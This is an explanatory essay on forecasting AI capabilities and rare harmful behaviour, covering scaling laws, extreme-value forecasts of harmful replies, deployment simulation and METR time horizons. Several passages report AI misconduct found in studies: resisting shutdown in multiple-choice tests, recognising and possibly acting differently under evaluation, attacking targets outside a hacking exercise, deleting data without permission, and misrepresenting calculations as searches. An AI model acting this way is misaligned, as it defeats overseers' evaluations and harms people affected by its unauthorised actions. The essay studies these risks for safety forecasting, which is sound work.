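Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97 adds less than one correct step on average but more than doubles the share of complete answers. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times in ten and appear to have no ability.

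Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that demands an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right choice first. They also made the abilities of image-processing networks appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough score.

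Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered scoring without partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, in which a model only has to pick the right category or option. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a score would begin to rise sharply.

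### When the harmful act needs every step

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The paper is more cautious and allows that models may have truly emergent abilities. The reassurance also depends on which real-world task the test represents. A student who gets nine of ten steps in a calculation right has learned most of the method, but an intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to take over a computer network may have gained nothing. For an act like that, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and a rise from 11 to 74 percent is a real increase in danger, even if the gains behind it were smooth.

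Using this analysis, forecasters can measure accuracy on each step, extrapolate it, and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But the calculation magnifies small errors. For a task of 50 steps, a forecast accuracy of 0.97 per step implies a 22 percent chance of success, but if the true accuracy is 0.99, the chance is 61 percent.

The forecaster also has to know the steps in advance and have a test for each. Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula implies, and a model that always fails at a particular step will never finish, even if it does well on the others.

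### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, during training. It used three measures: accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

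*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for some of this irregularity. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives probability 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to the only alternative, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share of their combined probability has fallen from 67 to 40 percent, so the larger model picks the wrong answer.

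A study of five model families and twelve benchmarks measured how closely results on individual questions followed training compute. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. For a measure that compared the right answer with the alternatives, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed compute even less closely, and using the Brier score did not restore predictability. A forecaster therefore also needs a trend for the probabilities of the wrong answers. OpenAI did not face this problem with HumanEval because that benchmark has no list of wrong answers to choose from.

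Some tasks may also have true thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studied a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers. With fewer layers, the network cannot carry out the necessary sequence of operations, so no change of scoring reveals a partial ability. The task is simple and artificial, so it shows that such thresholds can exist but not how common they are in practice. The possibility matters most to a safety argument when a model's design is about to change.

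### Trends that reversed

On some tasks, larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that researchers ran to find out how common this is. Entrants competed for a top prize of $100,000 by submitting tasks on which GPT-3 models got worse with size and explaining why the failure mattered. The contest identified eleven such tasks, on models with up to 280 billion parameters.

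Most of these trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as the largest in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. On others, it fell and then rose. The researchers attribute this to a distraction in these tasks, an easier task that resembles the intended one. On their account, a small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized model does the easier one and gets the wrong answer, and a large model does the intended one. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on one of the contest's tasks, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out.

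Five times the compute is about one year's growth at the rate Epoch AI measured. A harmful tendency that declined with size could therefore return in the next generation of models, just as these failures faded. Conversely, *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that a model design that does well on a benchmark at small scale may suddenly do worse as it grows. It adds that good results on established benchmarks may lead people to trust a model on tasks where it is getting worse.

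### How often benchmark scores follow a law

These cases could be rare exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked by going back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They asked whether each score followed a simple formula,

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x measures the model's loss on a held-out body of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend.

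Small differences in method also changed the result. The same team compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On another test, BoolQ, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the trend was clearer across the other group's wider range.

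The 39 percent figure describes one collection of tasks and one way of running them, so it is not a general rate of failure. The earlier study found that an average over many tasks was easier to predict than any single task. Such an average helps forecast general ability, but a safety argument about a particular dangerous skill cannot rely on it, because the other skills in the average can hide a jump in that one. In their 2026 review of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues add that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But developers change their data between model generations, which is when they most need the forecast.

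Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast the benchmark scores of language models, rather than looking for a single formula. They used records from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

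Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts missed by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual S-shaped formula missed by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The S-shaped formula and the broken power law had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. The network's accuracy fell much less on unfamiliar families. Its error bars were also about the right width, since ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

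The average error covers a wide range, from about half a point on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to more than five points on BoolQ. When the network predicted which of two models would end up with the better score, it was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It can only make predictions about a run that is already under way, so a developer could use it to decide whether to stop a run early, but a regulator could not use it to predict what next year's models will do. Because it learned from ordinary benchmarks, its record is little evidence of how well it would predict skills that appear in none of its training examples.

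### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

After pretraining, developers now use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the results with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

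R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the starting value and A is the ceiling. The model has made half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 2, close to the value in some of their runs, the model has made 10 percent of its possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90 percent at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid.

Their main test used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of maths problems. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and extended the run to 100,000. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's prediction dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's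 did not change. The two forms become almost identical at high compute, so the power law failed because it could not fit the earlier part of the run.

The forecast reached only twice the fitted compute, a much shorter extrapolation than the GPT-4 forecasts. The ceiling also applies only to a particular model and training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A safety argument that treated a fitted ceiling as a limit on AI would fail once a developer improved the model or training method.

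*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear trend, which has no ceiling. Meta had reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on maths problems and another on maths and code, fitted both curves, and then continued training to nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Beyond it, the maths run stayed closer to the log-linear trend, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but less so for coding and planning. The S-curve's success in 2025 therefore does not show which curve a new training run will follow.

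The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He read the slopes from charts OpenAI had published for its o1 and o3 models. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer, which lets the model reason longer, raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. At the rate for training, going from 20 to 80 percent by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord combined this with other estimates to conclude that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

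In Ord's account, the early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of total training compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases the total cost of training by only about 9 percent. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump before this became too expensive, then slower progress from training compute and more reliance on longer reasoning.

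The arithmetic in the cost argument is sound, but the exchange rate it uses is rough. That rate is based on a few company charts, mostly of results on mathematics tests, and one chart has no numbers on its compute axis. It also assumes a fixed training method, but Khatri and colleagues found that better methods and larger base models change both how fast performance improves and the level at which it plateaus.

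AI capabilities continued to rise quickly through 2026. This is consistent with Ord's slopes, since he allowed for one more jump and the overall pace also reflects pretraining, longer reasoning and better algorithms. But an analyst who had used his argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 would have been wrong, because other sources of progress can make up for poor returns from one.

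## Forecasting rare harmful behaviour from small tests

A developer can also extrapolate from a small number of queries to a much larger one. The model stays the same, but more queries give rare failures more chances to happen. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The trend tracks the harm itself, so the developer doesn't have to work out how loss or a benchmark score relates to danger.

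Suppose each query to a model independently has a one in ten million chance of getting a harmful reply. The chance of at least one harmful reply in n queries is then 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^n.

| Queries | Expected harmful replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 10 million | 1 | 63 percent |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost certain |

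If a test of 10,000 queries produces no harmful reply, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate near that limit would produce about 300,000 harmful replies in a billion queries. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton note that counting cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, because the count is almost always zero for both. Over a billion queries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10 percent at the higher rate and one in a hundred billion at the lower.

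### A risk score for each query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, describes a way to get more information from each test query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the query. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will usually pass an ordinary test, but it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of 0.000001.

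Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but Q(1,000,000) requires extrapolation. For this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

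log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−3. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend holds, it falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

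| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The developer may have seen no harmful replies, yet the forecast is that the worst of a billion queries would get one about 29 percent of the time.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also helps estimate the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent.

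### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the largest value is below x is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

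Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β) is tiny, so the chance of exceeding x, which is 1 − e^(−ε), is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of that chance is therefore about −(x−μ)/β, a straight line in x.

The theory does not establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they do, by analogy with the scaling laws for loss. Taking the worst of n queries is a little like optimising for harm with effort n, so the worst score might follow a similar law.

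Even a tail of the Gumbel type can curve over the range that matters. In a normal distribution, for example, one score in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 more than 3.09. A straight line through these points, with frequency on a log scale, puts the one-in-a-million score at 5.4, but the true value is 4.75. This forecast is too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake. If high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast is too low.

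### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

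They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
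| Share of queries above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions leading to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better on all four, but an error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. Larger tests helped, and when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution. This difference is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The two methods had similar errors when the researchers averaged the misalignment results over sets of ten questions.

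The simplest forecast is that deployment will be no worse than the worst test query. In a test that sampled up to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions for causing harm, this forecast had an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.17 for the extrapolated line.

The deployments in these tests were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but forecast errors usually grow with distance from the data, as they did for the model-sizing laws. The line also depends on only ten points, and the method gives no error range.

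### Where the tail changes

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across the prompts, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

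They trace the error to three sources. Random variation in the test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the test makes it too low. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes the model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including one, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on the rare kind, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the harm.

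This may explain why the forecasts in the Anthropic study were usually too high and these were too low. All the machine-written queries about a given substance came from the same instruction and probably resembled one another, whereas real prompts are more varied.

Even a small difference between test users and real users can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. A change in instructions can also have a large effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise during simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

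The forecast also cannot account for attackers who adapt. It treats queries as independent draws from an unchanging population, but these attackers learn from each refusal, so their later queries may be more dangerous than their earlier ones. Developers can test against adaptive attackers directly, as OpenAI does by recording whether a model withstands all of a set number of attempts, but the result applies only to attackers like those in the test.

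A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. A model that recognises a test may not behave better in it, but if it does, the measured elicitation probabilities will all be too low, and neither a larger test nor a better curve will correct them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Partly for this reason, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence about the model's alignment.

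### Other ways to estimate small probabilities

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most signs of a test by replaying real conversations. They take conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real ones. Across several releases, the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

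The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the behaviour of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also cannot detect events rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

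Importance sampling can estimate lower probabilities. The evaluator includes more of the inputs likely to cause failure, then corrects for this when calculating the failure rate. If a kind of input makes up a millionth of real use but a tenth of the test, each failure on it counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how Wu and Hilton compared this method with extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Importance sampling did better, but it requires the evaluator to know roughly which inputs are dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be unsafe.

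Another method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. An event with a probability of 10^−9 could be split into nine stages, with one case in ten passing each stage. A thousand samples per stage would then be enough for a rough estimate, whereas plain sampling would need billions. But errors multiply, so if the estimate at every stage is 10 percent too low, the final figure is 61 percent too low. The evaluator also needs a score that measures how close each case is to failure.

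In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues combine the two main approaches. They estimate each query's risk more efficiently, then apply extreme value theory to unseen queries. They split 7,725 queries into 30 percent for the test and 70 percent for the simulated deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test.

A better estimate still applies only to a particular population of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely twelve models were to use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the prompts.

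Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly make a forecast from a small sample of inputs, compare it with the worst results in a larger sample, and adjust the model to shrink the error. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by factors of 14 and 60. A version that changed the model very little cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer.

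### Forecasts in system cards

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used deployment simulation to predict that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. When it simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with real use, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rarer behaviours. It could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed its simulation method.

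OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to test GPT-6 Astra. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged none at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Both cards report rates counted in simulations and do not extrapolate from a fitted tail to rarer events. The Astra comparison is good evidence that serious misbehaviour became less common on tasks of this kind. The zero count at the highest level is much weaker evidence, because even if the monitor missed nothing, that count is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a rate as high as one in 18,000, or about 55 per million tasks.

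## The length of tasks AI can complete: the time-horizon trend

The forecasts discussed so far relate a result to something the developer controls, such as the compute for a run or the number of queries in a test. METR instead plots the time horizons of new AI models against their release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

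### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR tracks the results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes how the method works in practice.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
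2. An AI model with access to tools attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

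The curve in step 3 can be written

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two figures put k at about 0.8, and the rest of the curve follows.

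| Task length for a human | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99 percent |
| 5 minutes | 94 percent |
| 25 minutes | 80 percent |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50 percent |
| 12.5 hours | 20 percent |

The success rate that matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try again may need only a 20 percent chance of success, while a model that would be caught after one mistake needs far better odds than 80 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The 20 and 80 percent horizons are also not independent, because both come from a fitted curve with only two adjustable parameters. As METR notes, improvement on hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

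At a model's 50 percent time horizon, its success rate averages 50 percent across tasks but can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

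### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have started growing faster in 2024.

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 models again. The table gives the doubling time in days on both sets of tasks for fits that include different groups of models.

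| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The often-quoted doubling time of about four months refers to the 131-day estimate for models since 2023 on the new tasks.

Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 131 raises the growth rate from 1.9 doublings a year to 2.8. Only a little over a third of that rise appears on the old tasks, where the rate since 2023 was 2.2 doublings a year. The rest came with the new tasks and the somewhat different set of models. If the fit starts in 2024 instead, growth rises from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year, and about two thirds of the rise appears on the old tasks. So progress probably sped up, but the size of the change depends heavily on the starting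 year and the tasks. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run doubling time.

New tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends do not measure exactly the same thing.

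METR changed the tasks again for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main results as a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

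The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is good evidence that the faster pace continued through 2026 but weak evidence that it increased. It is shorter than the earlier figure of four months, but longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024 and almost the same as the 109 days on the original tasks.

### How precisely METR can measure the latest models

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The next month, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives a later estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would take over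 a year to grow that much.

The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. To find the length at which success falls to one half, METR needs plenty of both shorter and longer tasks. The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and used estimates for the rest. METR called the set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

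As fewer tasks remain hard for models, an analyst's choices affect the result more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. According to a summary of that analysis, other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Excluding the public tasks, which make up roughly 15 percent of the total, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent but hardly changes most models' results.

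These uncertainties affect METR's reassurance of November 2025, which extrapolated six months ahead from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411. Six months of growth would raise it to 5.5 hours at the long-run rate, 7.6 hours at the January rate for models since 2023, or 12 hours at the rate for models since 2024. Growth at the fastest rate from the top of the interval would give 29 hours, and a reassurance has to hold even at that level. METR's judgement covered only OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within three months.

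### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

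The spline is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

To check whether the spline was just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two models had better average scores than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same estimates.

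The finding therefore matters more for interpreting results from the GPT-4 era than for interpreting the latest ones. Some of the growth in horizons at that time came from models crossing a range of task lengths in which longer tasks were hardly any harder. This may also help explain why METR's January revision cut the GPT-4 models' horizons so much, because in that range a small change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

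Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. When rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from the pair's own spline do. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inexact.

A separate analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), found that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explains 81 percent of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. Both results can hold because a line can fit well overall and still fit poorly over one stretch. Neither result covers tasks longer than METR's, which Nguyen and Fithian put at up to 30 hours. They see no reason to assume that the pattern will continue for longer tasks. Another flat stretch in difficulty would make horizons jump without an equal gain in ability,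 while a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even if few or no people finished it. Allowing for uncertainty in these lengths widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

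Doubling times are more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate it would shift a forecast of when AI will complete tasks of a certain length by only about four months. But a safety rule meant to take effect at a horizon of 40 hours might actually take effect at 17 or 92.

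An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and METR would have underestimated recent models' horizons and overestimated the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Forecasts and outcomes

At a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 grows to about 6 hours by November 2026. METR's figure for that month was about 40 hours, or a work week, which is nearly seven times as long. The faster growth that Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2024 gave a better forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says this growth suggested one doubling every three to five months but came from only six data points. Doubling at that rate gives between 13 and 85 hours for November 2026. An analyst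 who dismissed the six points as too few would have made a much worse forecast, although nobody could know at the time that the change would last.

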